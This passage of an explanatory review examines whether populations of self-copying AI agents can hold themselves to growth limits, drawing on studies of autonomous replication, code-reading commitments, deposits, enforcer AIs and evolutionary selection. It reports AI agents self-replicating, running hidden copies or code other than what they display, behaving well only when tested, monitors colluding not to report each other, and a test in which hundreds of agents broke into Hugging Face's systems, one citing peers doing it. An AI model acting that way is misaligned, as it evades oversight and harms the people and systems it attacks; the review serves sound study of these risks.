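Liu and colleagues tested 21 versions of models from 2024 and 2025. Most started extra copies at least some of the time, but 14 of the 21 never completed the full task, and the best completed it in 70 per cent of runs. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports the first complete self-replication of this kind in tests, including copies that made further copies. The success rate rose from zero for GPT-5 to 33 per cent for GPT-5.4.

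A more cautious review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), calls the evidence on autonomous replication speculative and conflicting, and finds no sustained replication without human help under realistic conditions. However, the two studies it considers on this point date from 2025 and reach opposite conclusions, so the review is weak evidence about later models.

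Making a copy is also much easier than sustaining a growing population. In Crawley and Tanaka's formula for agents that work alone, a success rate of one in three leads to growth only if the number of new agents added by each success (κ) is more than three times the share of agents shut down in each period (μ). If defenders shut down half of the agents in each period, each success would have to add more than 1.5 new agents. If they shut down nine-tenths, each success would have to add more than 2.7.

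## Can AI agents commit themselves in ways people cannot?

An agent that wants to reassure its neighbours by promising to stay small needs to back that promise with a commitment device, meaning anything that removes or penalises the option to break it later. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that limiting one's own options can be an advantage. However, *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that this only works if others believe the limit will hold.

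People make conditional commitments too. In a legal contract, each side binds itself on condition that the other does the same. A seller's promise to match any competitor's price is another example, and *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* notes that such promises can keep prices as high as a monopolist would set them. But contracts depend on courts to enforce them, and human rulers find it hard to bind themselves because they control the courts. Software agents may have another option, because they can show one another the code that determines what they will do.

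### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, started from the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In his example, two programmers are choosing whether to open their disk space to public use. Each submits a program that can read the other's text before making the choice. A program could restrain itself if the other is identical to it, and expand otherwise.

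In the two-agent game described earlier, each agent gets 3 if both restrain themselves and 1 if both expand, while an agent that expands alone gets 5. If both agents submit Tennenholtz's program, the texts match and each gets 3. If one agent submits anything else, the texts differ, so the other agent's program expands and the agent that switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium even if the agents meet only once.

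Here the victim of a breach responds in the same round, instead of waiting a round as in the repeated game. That would help enforce a growth limit, because an agent that has expanded for a round may already be too strong to punish.

Tennenholtz extends the idea to any number of players. With ten agents, for example, each program would compare the other nine with itself, and if one differed, the rest would hold that agent to the lowest payoff they could. He proves that such programs can support the wide range of outcomes that the folk theorem allows, without requiring the agents to be patient. That range includes very unfair divisions and unlimited expansion. The proof also covers only one deviating player at a time, so it does not rule out four agents switching programs together.

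Exact matching is brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that even adding a comment to the code, which doesn't change how it runs, would end cooperation. If any of the ten agents installed a routine update, it would therefore break the limit for everyone, even if it never used more than its 100 processors.

### Allowing for differences in code

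A more tolerant program restrains itself if it can prove that the other program will too. It searches for a proof up to some fixed length and expands if it doesn't find one. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) is an early example of this approach.

When two such programs meet, both can restrain themselves even though each needs a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. It says, roughly, that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both programs restrain themselves. If S has a proof short enough for both programs to find, they will restrain themselves, which makes S true. The system can prove this from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove S. Both programs will then find a proof of S and restrain themselves, but only if they search through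 long enough proofs.

No opponent can exploit this program, because it holds back only after proving that the other will, and a sound system proves only true statements. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) verifies these results with Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It also shows that a program that restrains itself by default, and expands only if it can prove that the other will expand, loses to one that expands by default and restrains itself only if it can prove that the other will show restraint.

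Duclaux and colleagues then simulated populations of eight simple programs, in which those with higher payoffs became more common. Mutual expansion was still an equilibrium, but every population they started at random ended in full cooperation. This is encouraging, but the result could change with the set of programs. In one larger set they tried, 97.5 per cent of populations reached full cooperation.

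It may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, so *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies programs that run their opponents rather than prove things about them. The simplest holds back unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies what it does. Sometimes holding back unconditionally keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. If ε is 0.05, the chain ends after an average of 20 runs. An opponent that always expands would get 5 one time in twenty and 1 otherwise, which averages 1.2, while holding back would get it 3.

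With ten agents, each program would have to simulate nine others, each of which would simulate nine more, and the process might never end. Simulating one agent at random doesn't solve the problem, because a program that detects another expanding can't determine whether it is breaking the limit or punishing a third agent that did. Cooper and colleagues give all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many layers of simulation to run. They prove that this ends the process and supports nearly every outcome that exact matching does. Without a shared source of random numbers, simulation supports fewer outcomes.

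### Language models as readers of code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can do some of this reading. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and descriptive class names, and 84 per cent after they scrambled all the names in the code.

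Newer models would probably do better, but a group needs very high accuracy. An agent that judges each partner correctly 88 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will judge all nine correctly only about 32 per cent of the time. The strategies also came from a public library, whereas an agent trying to hide its intentions would write code that was harder to read.

In a second experiment, agents built on the Chinese model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other and revised them over ten rounds after seeing the opponent's previous version. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to cooperate honestly, some to deceive when it helped, and some to maximise their score. Only the deceptive agents often wrote code designed to mislead, and they didn't score much more than their opponents. After the first round, the programs read the opponent's code much less during play and relied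 more on past behaviour.

The researchers then used the average payoffs to model which types would spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over and remain stable. In a more complex coin-collecting game, the score-maximisers replaced both. Being able to read code therefore didn't reliably lead to cooperation. The conditions were also unusually favourable, because the experimenters ran the programs and no agent could show one program while running another.

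### Deposits that a breach forfeits

An agent could instead hand over a deposit that it loses if it exceeds the limit. A smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain together), could hold the deposit and confiscate it automatically. If D is the value of the deposit, p the chance of detection and G the gain from a breach, the deposit deters the breach when

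p × D > G.

Suppose an agent expects to earn 10 a round for five rounds by running fifty extra processors, so G is 50. The deposit must be worth more than 62.5 if the others detect four breaches in five, and more than 250 if they detect only one in five.

Deposits work best against small breaches. If an agent could use its extra processors to overtake the rest, G would be the value of controlling the whole population, and no agent could afford a large enough deposit.

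Processors might make a better deposit than money, because confiscating them would make an offender smaller, while a fine would leave all its machines running. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could pledge computing time, though it leaves the detailed design to future work.

However, deposits also burden honest agents. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes an agent that builds a reputation that brings it business, but can cheat its customers at any time and start again with a damaged reputation or a new name. If it can recover quickly, fear of losing its reputation may not keep it honest. A deposit makes cheating less attractive but can also make honest work more expensive. If each of the ten agents had to leave 20 of its 100 processors idle as a deposit, the group would give up a fifth of its capacity to protect the limit.

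The technology for simple deposits already exists. Gatta and colleagues describe proposed standards on the Ethereum blockchain for recording agents' identities and reputations, and for holding payment until an agent has finished a job. A growth limit is harder to automate, because a blockchain can't measure how many processors each agent is using in a data centre. Somebody would have to report that number, and an offender could bribe or deceive them.

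If humans run the blockchain's computers, they can act as an external enforcer. If the ten agents run them, a coalition that controls enough of the computers could rewrite the ledger and take back its deposits.

### Contracts that check every action

Some breaches do more harm than any later penalty could make up for. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) aims to prevent breaches altogether. In its system, an agent works inside a sealed software environment called the Airlock and can act on the outside world only through it. Before each action, the agent must supply a proof that the action keeps to the contract. A small program checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

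In one example, an agent booking a family's trip may commit no more than 2,000 euros. It can choose the hotels and the order of payments freely, but must prove that each payment, including fees, keeps the total within the budget. Checking a proof is easy even when finding one is difficult, so the family has to trust only a small amount of software. The guarantee holds even for a malicious agent, as long as the software works and correctly models the effects of each action.

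A similar contract could limit an agent to 100 processors and stop it from sending copies of itself elsewhere. But Ciliberto and colleagues developed their method for one agent under one contract, and limiting a whole society's growth would require every agent to stay inside an Airlock. If the agents owned the machines, they could change the software or move out, so one would still have to explain why each of them chose to stay.

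*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes using smart contracts to govern a whole economy. Agents would debate and vote on rules, then write them into the contracts. Ordinary software would do the work within those rules, and humans would judge violations. Every agent would have an identified human owner who answers for its conduct. If the humans were slow to react, automatic safeguards could freeze suspicious work.

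The agents in AgentCity would govern only part of their economy, setting the budgets, deadlines and quality standards for particular jobs. Humans would write the foundational contracts, which no agent could alter, and would set the minimum deposits and the conditions for freezing an agent's work. The limits would therefore rely on an external enforcer.

Ruan and Zhang describe an experiment, with a design fixed in advance, in which 50 to 1,000 agents share a limited pool of resources. Their abstract gives no results. A companion working paper, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), adds forfeitable deposits and a progressive tax to stop any agent from becoming a monopoly. This would act as a soft limit on growth. The paper illustrates the design with a hypothetical case of settling payments between countries. Both papers come from the NetX Foundation, and the companion paper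 builds its system around NetX's own blockchain and token, so independent tests would be especially useful.

### Building an enforcer together

Agents that don't trust one another might be able to build a new agent that they all trust. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that rivals with different values could agree on a compromise, design AI systems to pursue it, and then give those systems enough military power to enforce it.

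Hurwicz observed that some officials need no guard because they are honest by conviction. The builders of an AI enforcer would try to build that conviction into it and test for it in advance. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also suggest ways to stop its goals from drifting, such as having fresh copies of the original system review important decisions or having many copies with different experiences vote. But they argue only that such an institution would be feasible, and its feasibility depends on learning how to reliably give AI systems the intended goals.

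The limit would be self-enforcing only while the agents were building the enforcer. During that time, each agent would have to prefer helping to sabotaging the project or secretly programming the enforcer in its own favour. Once the enforcer could defeat all ten together, they would obey because of what it might do to them, rather than how they might respond to one another. They would have given themselves a ruler, perhaps a more reliable one than King John, but they could not remove it if they had designed it badly.

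The ruler might also have to keep growing. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that a less capable AI system might struggle to supervise a more capable one. A dominant institution might therefore need to stay at the forefront of AI, possibly by banning better systems. If the ten agents improved their software, their enforcer would have to improve too.

The agents could keep the power to switch the enforcer off. If any six of the ten could switch it off, the enforcer would need their continuing support, and the limit would again depend on the members' own choices. But six agents that wanted to take processors from the other four could first switch off the enforcer. If shutting it down needed all ten votes, a corrupt enforcer could protect itself by bribing one agent. As with Bandeira's voting rules, a threshold in between might work better, but only if no group of that size wanted to exploit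 the rest, which is the danger the enforcer was supposed to remove.

### Is the code on display in control?

An agent might publish a program that keeps the limit but run one that doesn't. Duclaux and colleagues prove that this would remove the benefit of showing code. If each player can replace its program with one that looks the same to its opponent but takes whatever action the player wants, the equilibria in which players do not randomise have the same outcomes as those of the ordinary game, where there is no code to read. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, this means both players expand.

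One partial solution is remote attestation, which Ciliberto and colleagues use to let parties check the Airlock. A chip reports what software a machine has loaded and signs the report with a secret key that is hard to extract. Other agents can then check that the machine is running the published code, as long as they trust the chip and its manufacturer. An agent that made its own chips could design them to sign false reports.

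Attestation can't rule out copies elsewhere. An agent could run a compliant program on every machine it declares and keep another copy, which has made no commitments, on a machine nobody else knows about. Other agents could look for hidden data centres by tracking electricity and chip deliveries, but they could easily miss a small or dormant copy.

The agent could also change its code after an inspection. *Conditional Recall* lists this among the weaknesses of commitments based on source code. Inspectors could repeat the check every hour, or the agent could use hardware that blocks changes. But an agent that can't change its code can't repair faults or adapt to new conditions. If it can change everything except the code that enforces the limit, the other agents need to be sure that none of its changes can bypass that code.

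Inspectors could have a complete copy of a large trained network and still not know what it would do, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. They could test the network in simulation instead of proving how it will behave, but it might recognise a test and behave well only during it. Duclaux and colleagues point out that testing deters cheating only if an agent can't tell tests from real situations. The Airlock offers a way round this by checking the network's actions without having to understand its reasoning.

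The agents may not need perfect knowledge of one another. Duclaux and colleagues ran further simulations in which each program received only a clue about which of the eight programs it faced. Some programs cooperated if they estimated at least a 50 per cent chance that their opponent was one they would cooperate with. For these, full cooperation became possible once the clue removed 14 per cent of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. For programs that required an 80 per cent chance, the clue had to remove 48 per cent, and programs that required certainty needed complete information. These figures are for one type of clue, based on how the programs behave. Real agents could be much harder to identify, because they could design new programs to look trustworthy.

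### Threats and races to commit

Commitment devices make both promises and threats more credible. Suppose one agent irrevocably commits to taking 400 of the 1,000 processors and destroying the whole pool if anyone resists. If the other nine believe the threat, they do better to accept about 67 processors each than to resist and end up with none. Without the commitment, they might resist, because the agent would lose its own 400 processors if it destroyed the pool.

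Agents that expect such threats have a reason to commit first. If two agents commit to incompatible demands before seeing each other's, both may have to carry out their threats, and everyone loses the pool. Agents that fear being second could also bind themselves before thinking through the consequences. This risk is theoretical, but it would be greater for software that can rewrite itself in seconds than for governments that need months to ratify a treaty.

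Tennenholtz's model has no such race, because neither player can see the other's program before choosing its own. Agents could imitate this by agreeing to publish their programs at the same moment, although one might have secretly committed itself earlier. The other nine could also commit in advance to resisting any agent that demanded more than 100 processors, whatever it threatened. An agent that read their programs would then have nothing to gain from a threat. But if an agent had already bound itself to a threat without reading their programs, their resistance would destroy the pool.

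Even commitments that help every member of a group can harm outsiders, as price-matching promises can harm customers. Duclaux and colleagues worry mainly about AI systems that people use to check other AI systems' work. Two systems that could read each other's code might reliably agree not to report each other's misconduct. The researchers therefore suggest that designers control how much such systems can learn about each other. But restricting what agents know about each other would make it harder for them to trust each other to keep a growth limit.

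## Does mutual policing survive copying and selection?

The commitments described so far bind agents that already exist. But a population of software agents keeps changing, because some agents make more copies than others and the copies may differ from the originals. After many rounds of copying, the surviving agents could follow quite different rules from the agents that first agreed to the limit, even if no agent ever decided to break it.

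### Why selection favours expansion

Suppose that one agent in a thousand spends all its output on making copies, while the others spend half. If each agent's share of the next generation is proportional to what it spends, the ratio of big spenders to the rest doubles every generation, and the big spenders become the majority after ten. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applied this reasoning to the development of AI and predicted that the most widely copied traits would endanger people.

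Selection can change how agents behave even if they don't want to spread or know that they are competing. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, set up markets of twenty agents that answered arithmetic questions. The agents all used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before each task). When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using an altered copy of a profitable agent's prompt. In markets that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent over 25 rounds. In markets that charged for the length of answers instead, accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. The agents never learned how the market paid them or how well they had done.

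*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans choose which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the environment selects them. Human breeders might favour restrained agents, much as farmers favoured tame animals. In an ecosystem without an external enforcer, restrained agents become rarer unless other agents' behaviour makes restraint advantageous.

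### A game about trade and expansion

Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, asks whether agents can reward restraint through their choice of trading partners. In his game, half the agents grow barley and half grow hops, and each needs a partner with the other crop to brew beer. Both must agree to trade, and each can first read the other's constitution, the list of principles it follows. Each agent then sends some of its beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion. Some farms die in every round, and agents win the vacant places in proportion to their investment.

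Agents give up growth when they send beer to humans, so a rule that requires them to send it acts as a limit on growth. Because the number of farms never changes, the game can test whether restrained agents survive among unrestrained ones, but not whether the whole population stays small.

In the earlier models, agents keep a limit because they foresee the punishment for breaking it. Chassang's agents follow inherited principles without foreseeing the consequences, so refusing to trade with an offender leaves it with fewer descendants but doesn't deter it.

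Let μ(x) be the share of agents with constitution x, f(x) the average amount each of them invests, and f̄ the average investment across the whole population. The shares change according to the replicator equation:

dμ(x)/dt = μ(x) × [f(x) − f̄] / f̄.

A constitution spreads if its followers invest more than average and declines if they invest less. Suppose each trade gives an agent one unit of beer. An altruist that trades with everyone and sends half its beer to humans invests 0.5 units a round. A selfish agent invests the whole unit, and altruists still trade with it, so selfish agents spread until no altruists remain.

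### Why a chain of enforcement unravels

Altruists could protect themselves by trading only with agents that share. A selfish newcomer would then find no partners and have nothing to invest. But an agent that shares and trades with everyone would do just as well as altruists who refuse to trade with selfish agents, because nobody checks who it trades with. Such agents could become common by chance, and selfish agents could then trade with them.

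The enforcers could add a rule against trading with agents that aren't selective, then another against trading with agents that lack that rule, and so on. Chassang proves that no finite list of such rules is enough. Nobody checks whether others follow the highest rule in use, so an agent that drops it loses no partners and may gain some. Its descendants never become rarer relative to those of otherwise identical agents that kept the rule. Once the highest rule has gone, nobody enforces the one below it, so agents can drop that too without losing partners.

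A population is evolutionarily stable if it returns to its former make-up after a small number of different agents enter it. Populations with a finite list of rules are not stable, though sometimes they fall only slightly short, because an agent that drops the highest rule may gain nothing by it and spread only through luck. A wholly selfish population is stable because a newcomer that shares has less to invest than the selfish agents around it, and one that refuses selfish partners has nobody to trade with.

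### Closing the circle

Hurwicz avoided an endless chain of guardians by arranging them in a circle, and Chassang's solution is similar. Chassang's norm enforcers share with humans and refuse any partner that doesn't share or doesn't enforce the same rules, including the rule about refusing partners. This leaves no highest rule that an agent can safely drop, because dropping any rule is a breach.

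Let s be the share of beer that norm enforcers send to humans, and ε the share of the population that follows some other constitution. A norm enforcer finds a willing partner with probability 1 − ε and then invests 1 − s, so it invests (1 − s)(1 − ε) on average. The newcomers can trade only among themselves, so each invests at most ε. The norm enforcers do better when

(1 − s)(1 − ε) > ε,

which means ε < (1 − s)/(2 − s). If they send half their beer to humans, they can repel any group of newcomers that makes up less than a third of the population. This makes them evolutionarily stable.

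### Mutations that keep coming

Evolutionary stability concerns a single small invasion, but copying errors and revised constitutions would keep producing new kinds of agents. In a small group, a few of these agents might take over by chance. Chassang therefore also asks whether norm enforcers are stochastically stable, meaning that a finite population still consists of them much of the time as mutations become very rare but never stop.

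Suppose that k of N agents are selfish, the rest are norm enforcers, and one agent dies and leaves a vacancy at a time. A selfish agent invests k/N on average and a norm enforcer invests (1 − s)(N − k)/N. The number of selfish agents is then more likely to fall than to rise by a factor of

(1 − s)(N − k)/k.

With ten agents and a sharing rate of one half, this factor is 4.5 when one agent is selfish, but only 0.75 when four are. Combining the factors for every step gives the chance that a single newcomer's descendants eventually replace everyone else:

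- a selfish agent among norm enforcers: 1/(2 − s)^(N−1);
- a norm enforcer among selfish agents: [(1 − s)/(2 − s)]^(N−1).

In the group of ten, these chances are about 1 in 38 and 1 in 19,683. If mutations are rare and equally common in both directions, norm enforcers make up this share of the population in the long run:

(1 − s)^(N−1) / [1 + (1 − s)^(N−1)].

That comes to 1 in 513, or about 0.2 per cent. The next table applies the formulas to other sharing rates.

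| Share of beer sent to humans | Share of newcomers below which norm enforcers win | Long-run share of norm enforcers in a group of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 47 per cent | 28 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 43 per cent | 7 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 33 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| 75 per cent | 20 per cent | 0.0004 per cent |

Chassang considers even these figures optimistic, because there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it once it has gone.

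In a larger group, the long-run share is smaller but the collapse takes longer. With 100 agents and a sharing rate of one half, a lone selfish newcomer has about a 1 in 270 quadrillion chance of taking over. Norm enforcers could then last almost indefinitely if mutations were rare and came one at a time. A greater danger would be a change that made many agents selfish at once, such as a faulty software update that affected 40 of the 100.

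### Enforcers that wait for a majority

Norm enforcers do badly in a minority because they keep giving beer away and refusing trades when most other agents don't. Chassang instead proposes a conditional enforcer, which he calls "pragmatic". It shares with humans and excludes other agents only when enough of the population is its own kind.

Let p be the share of conditional enforcers in the population. Their behaviour depends on three thresholds:

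| Share of conditional enforcers | Whom they trade with | What they send to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Below p₁ | Everyone | Nothing |
| From p₁ to p₂ | Only conditional enforcers | Nothing |
| From p₂ to p₃ | Only conditional enforcers | A share that rises from zero to s |
| p₃ or more | Only conditional enforcers | The full share, s |

Chassang proves that conditional enforcers are stochastically stable against selfish agents if p₁ is at least one half and p₂ is at least as large as both p₁ and 1/(2 − s). When conditional enforcers make up less than a fraction p₁ of the population, both kinds of agent invest the same amount. At p₁ and above, conditional enforcers are at least half of the population, so they find partners at least as easily as selfish agents. They start sharing beer only at p₂, when they find partners often enough to make up for what they give away. They therefore never invest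 less than selfish agents, and under rare and symmetrical mutation the population consists entirely of conditional enforcers at least half the time.

Suppose conditional enforcers in a group of ten exclude others once there are five enforcers, start sharing once there are eight, and send half their beer to humans once there are nine. By Chassang's formulas, they are then in complete control about 98 per cent of the time in the long run, compared with 0.2 per cent for ordinary norm enforcers. A single conditional enforcer also takes over a selfish group about one time in seven.

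However, humans receive nothing until at least eight of the ten agents are conditional enforcers. A growth limit that worked this way would lapse whenever too few agents kept it, and all the agents would resume expanding. The agents would also need to know how many others were conditional enforcers, which might be difficult in a large population.

People also often wait for support before they punish. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) points out that people gang up on free riders when it is worthwhile, whereas earlier evolutionary models assumed that they punish without coordinating. In the experiments in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (Baum and Richerson, 2025), successive groups of ten students played a game in which they could contribute to a common fund and punish those who didn't. Punishment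 worked better when more students joined in, and the groups got better at coordinating it over the generations.

However, language models do not necessarily behave like the students. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents in a similar game contributed slightly less when they had the chance to punish each other. Agents that contributed more tended to receive more punishment, although a model with 32 billion parameters punished low contributors instead.

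Robert Boyd and three colleagues argued in 2003 that altruistic punishment, which harms the punisher but benefits the group, could have evolved among people because groups with punishers cooperate more and so do better than other groups. Punishing also becomes less of a burden as offenders become rare. Chassang notes that this process helps his agents less, because sending beer to humans slows the whole group's growth. A population that kept a growth limit would similarly fall behind any neighbouring population that didn't.

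### One hundred farms run by a language model

Chassang also tested the constitutions in a simulation. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna made the decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds, with 10 runs for each starting constitution. Forty farms died in each round, and each new farm inherited the constitution of the farm that won it.

The farms also revised their constitutions after every round. Each constitution could hold up to ten principles and was the farm's only memory, so information about which seeds grew best competed for space with the rules on sharing. Each round, every farm also had a one in four chance that the model would rewrite one of its principles from scratch.

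The altruists' constitution required them to return at least half their beer to humans and avoid rotten seeds. The enforcers also refused partners that hadn't committed to returning at least 40 per cent. The norm enforcers also refused partners that weren't similarly selective. The conditional enforcers gave only 30 per cent when their partner hadn't committed to sharing, and relaxed their trading rules if farms had returned less than 40 per cent of all beer in the previous round.

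| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Beer sent to humans | Beer invested in expansion | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 14,645 | 99.1% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 12,376 | 91.8% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 9,562 | 76.3% |
| Conditional enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 8,828 | 76.5% |

The conditional enforcers' lead in beer sent to humans was borderline statistically significant, and the difference between enforcers and norm enforcers could easily be due to chance. The share of beer going to humans, which Chassang uses as his measure of alignment, declined under all four constitutions. Conditional enforcers kept it higher throughout but couldn't stop the decline. Under the other three constitutions, it averaged only about 6 per cent in the last twenty rounds.

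Refused trades caused part of the fall in expansion. Norm enforcers invested 5,083 fewer units of beer in expansion than altruists did, but sent only 1,101 more to humans. Nobody brewed the other 3,982 units, even though both groups grew almost equal amounts of barley and hops. Many farms were still refusing trades late in the runs, after most of the sharing had stopped, so a habit of punishing others can evidently outlast the rule it was meant to protect.

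Chassang repeated the experiment with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, and the constitutions ranked in the same order. The conditional enforcers also did best in two single runs with OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, though in one, norm enforcers did worse than ordinary enforcers.

It is unclear how much of the decline selection caused. If the random rewriting was equally likely to hit each of the ten places in a constitution, it had a 2.5 per cent chance of replacing a farm's main sharing principle each round. At that rate, only about 8 per cent of lines of descent would keep the original principle for 100 rounds, even if vacant farms went to owners at random. Some rewritten principles might still call for sharing, but rewriting alone could have caused a large decline.

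Pilgrim and colleagues guarded against this problem by running markets with copying and mutation but no selection. Accuracy in these markets rose from 38 to 67 per cent, although the change was not statistically significant. Chassang's simulation has no such control. Comparing his four constitutions is more informative, because all went through the same revision process. But the conditional enforcers' constitution mentions sharing in three principles and the altruists' in only one, so rewriting was less likely to remove every mention of sharing from the enforcers' constitution.

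### Seeing a partner's rules

Chassang's agents base their trading decisions on one another's constitutions, but even an honest agent may not always follow the constitution it displays. Other agents could judge it by its behaviour instead, but they would make errors in measuring that behaviour. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, prove that in their model even tiny errors undermine restraint.

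In one economic model, firms use machines that produce consumer goods and copies of themselves. In an efficient economy, each machine makes one copy to replace itself and spends the rest of its effort on goods. If buyers know exactly how each machine behaves, they can set a low price for machines that make too many copies. Firms then have no reason to supply those machines with enough electricity to spread.

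Now suppose that buyers see the number of copies a machine makes plus a random error of at most a in either direction. They can be sure that a machine makes too many copies only if the number they see is higher than an efficient machine could ever produce. For a machine that makes 1 + d copies, with d no larger than a, the chance of this is d²/(2a²) if small errors are more likely than large ones in a simple triangular pattern. Even if buyers destroy all the copies of every machine they detect, such a machine leaves an average of

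(1 + d)[1 − d²/(2a²)].

If a is 0.1, buyers detect about one in eight of the machines that make 5 per cent too many copies, so these machines leave 0.92 copies each on average and die out. Buyers detect only one in 200 of the machines that make 1 per cent too many, so these leave 1.005 copies each on average and spread. Ely and Szentes prove that, however accurate the signal, the only stable outcome is that machines produce only machines and people consume nothing.

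Their theorem doesn't establish how long this takes. In the example, making the errors ten times smaller would reduce the fastest invader's advantage from about 0.5 per cent a generation to about 0.005 per cent. Better inspection could therefore preserve a limit for a long time, though not forever. The model also leaves humans in control of the electricity, so its agents don't govern themselves.

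Chassang's simulation had a similar gap because enforcers returned half their beer but accepted partners that promised only 40 per cent. A farm that cut its contribution to 40 per cent could keep all its partners and invest 20 per cent more. Enforcers could close the gap by requiring exactly half, but with imperfect measurements they would then refuse many honest partners.

Selection can also favour agents that only appear to comply. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) argues that models face pressure to signal alignment when they must pass imperfect tests to survive. In Lo and Zhao's model (*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, 2026), strong penalties and imperfect evaluation can together make evasion more successful than genuine compliance.

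Lo and Zhao also describe a way for selection to favour restraint. AI systems that share software or hardware may all fail at once and then depend on humans to restore them. If humans mainly restore the systems that have helped them, helping works as insurance. This protection disappears if humans can't tell which systems helped, or if the systems can restore themselves. Checking which systems helped also takes work from a few people while everyone benefits, so people may stop doing it, much as agents drop a rule that nobody enforces.

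Agents could try the same method by keeping backups of one another and restoring only those that had observed the growth limit, but this would not deter an agent that kept its own backup elsewhere.

### Producing alone and spreading ideas

A refusal to trade hurts only agents that need to trade. Suppose an agent can brew 1 unit of beer with a partner and v units alone. A single selfish agent among norm enforcers invests all v units, while each enforcer sends a share s of its beer to humans and invests about 1 − s. The selfish agent spreads if v is greater than 1 − s. For example, if enforcers send half their beer to humans, they can't keep out a selfish agent that produces more than half as much alone as with a partner.

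Chassang accepts that mutual policing can't work if production becomes concentrated. He adds that many separate agents could still trade with one another even if they all relied on language models from a few companies.

He also assumes that principles spread when a successful agent copies itself whole. But an agent can persuade others to adopt its principles without replacing them. In a 2026 test at OpenAI, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They shared discoveries and stolen credentials on a message board that one of them had started. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task's intended scope, but went ahead because "task impossible, peers doing it". Another called it "clearly unethical" and refused.

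Chassang compares this with bacteria, which can pass genes for antibiotic resistance directly to one another, even across species. Ideas that spread this way could undermine a growth limit much faster than copying whole agents would. Refusing to trade with an offender wouldn't stop it from persuading other agents, unless they also refused to read its messages. But norm enforcers could use the same channels to win agents over.

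Software can also change in more directed ways than organisms do. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes that AI systems could inherit what earlier versions learned and improve by design, instead of relying on chance mutations. An agent could work out which small change its partners were least likely to notice. It could also foresee being excluded and decide to keep to the limit, which Chassang's agents never do.

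### Programs that evolved not to steal

Selection doesn't always favour agents that take as much as they can. In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) started with 16,384 programs, each made of 32 random bytes of machine code. In every round, the simulation paired them up and gave each program 24 units of energy. Each instruction used one unit, and the program with more energy tended to run faster. A program reproduced by writing its own code over its partner's. It could also steal its partner's energy, but it lost a fifth of what it took.

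Programs that could copy themselves emerged from the random code, and they rarely stole, even though they met partners at random and couldn't remember past encounters. Pairs that stole from each other wasted energy and slowed down, which made it harder to finish copying themselves. But stealing didn't disappear. In further tests that made it easier for stealing to evolve, thieves averaged between 8 and 31 per cent of the population, depending on how much they took at a time.

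Jha and colleagues used a simpler model to examine why honest programs did well. Two honest agents each gained 2 units of energy when they met, and two thieves each lost 0.5. A thief that met an honest agent gained 3.5, and its victim lost 2. With the same gains and losses, thieves took over when the agents' energy after the meeting determined which of them reproduced, but honest agents took over when their energy before the meeting was used instead.

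Chassang's farms resemble the case in which thieves win, because beer withheld from humans buys new farms in the same round. Agents with a growth limit could require a delay before anyone turned new resources into copies, which would give the others time to check for a breach. But an agent willing to break the limit might also ignore the delay.

The programs' restraint also depended on their surroundings. When some places received much more energy than others, populations whose programs met random partners stayed simple and short of energy. Populations whose programs met only their neighbours did much better.

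Not stealing is also different from limiting growth. Jha and colleagues count a program as cooperative if it doesn't steal while reproducing, even though it reproduces by overwriting its partner. Selection discouraged stealing because stealing wasted energy that the programs that stole needed. Selection would support a growth limit in the same way only if expansion destroyed something the expanding agents needed.

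## Do groups of language-model agents keep the limits they set?

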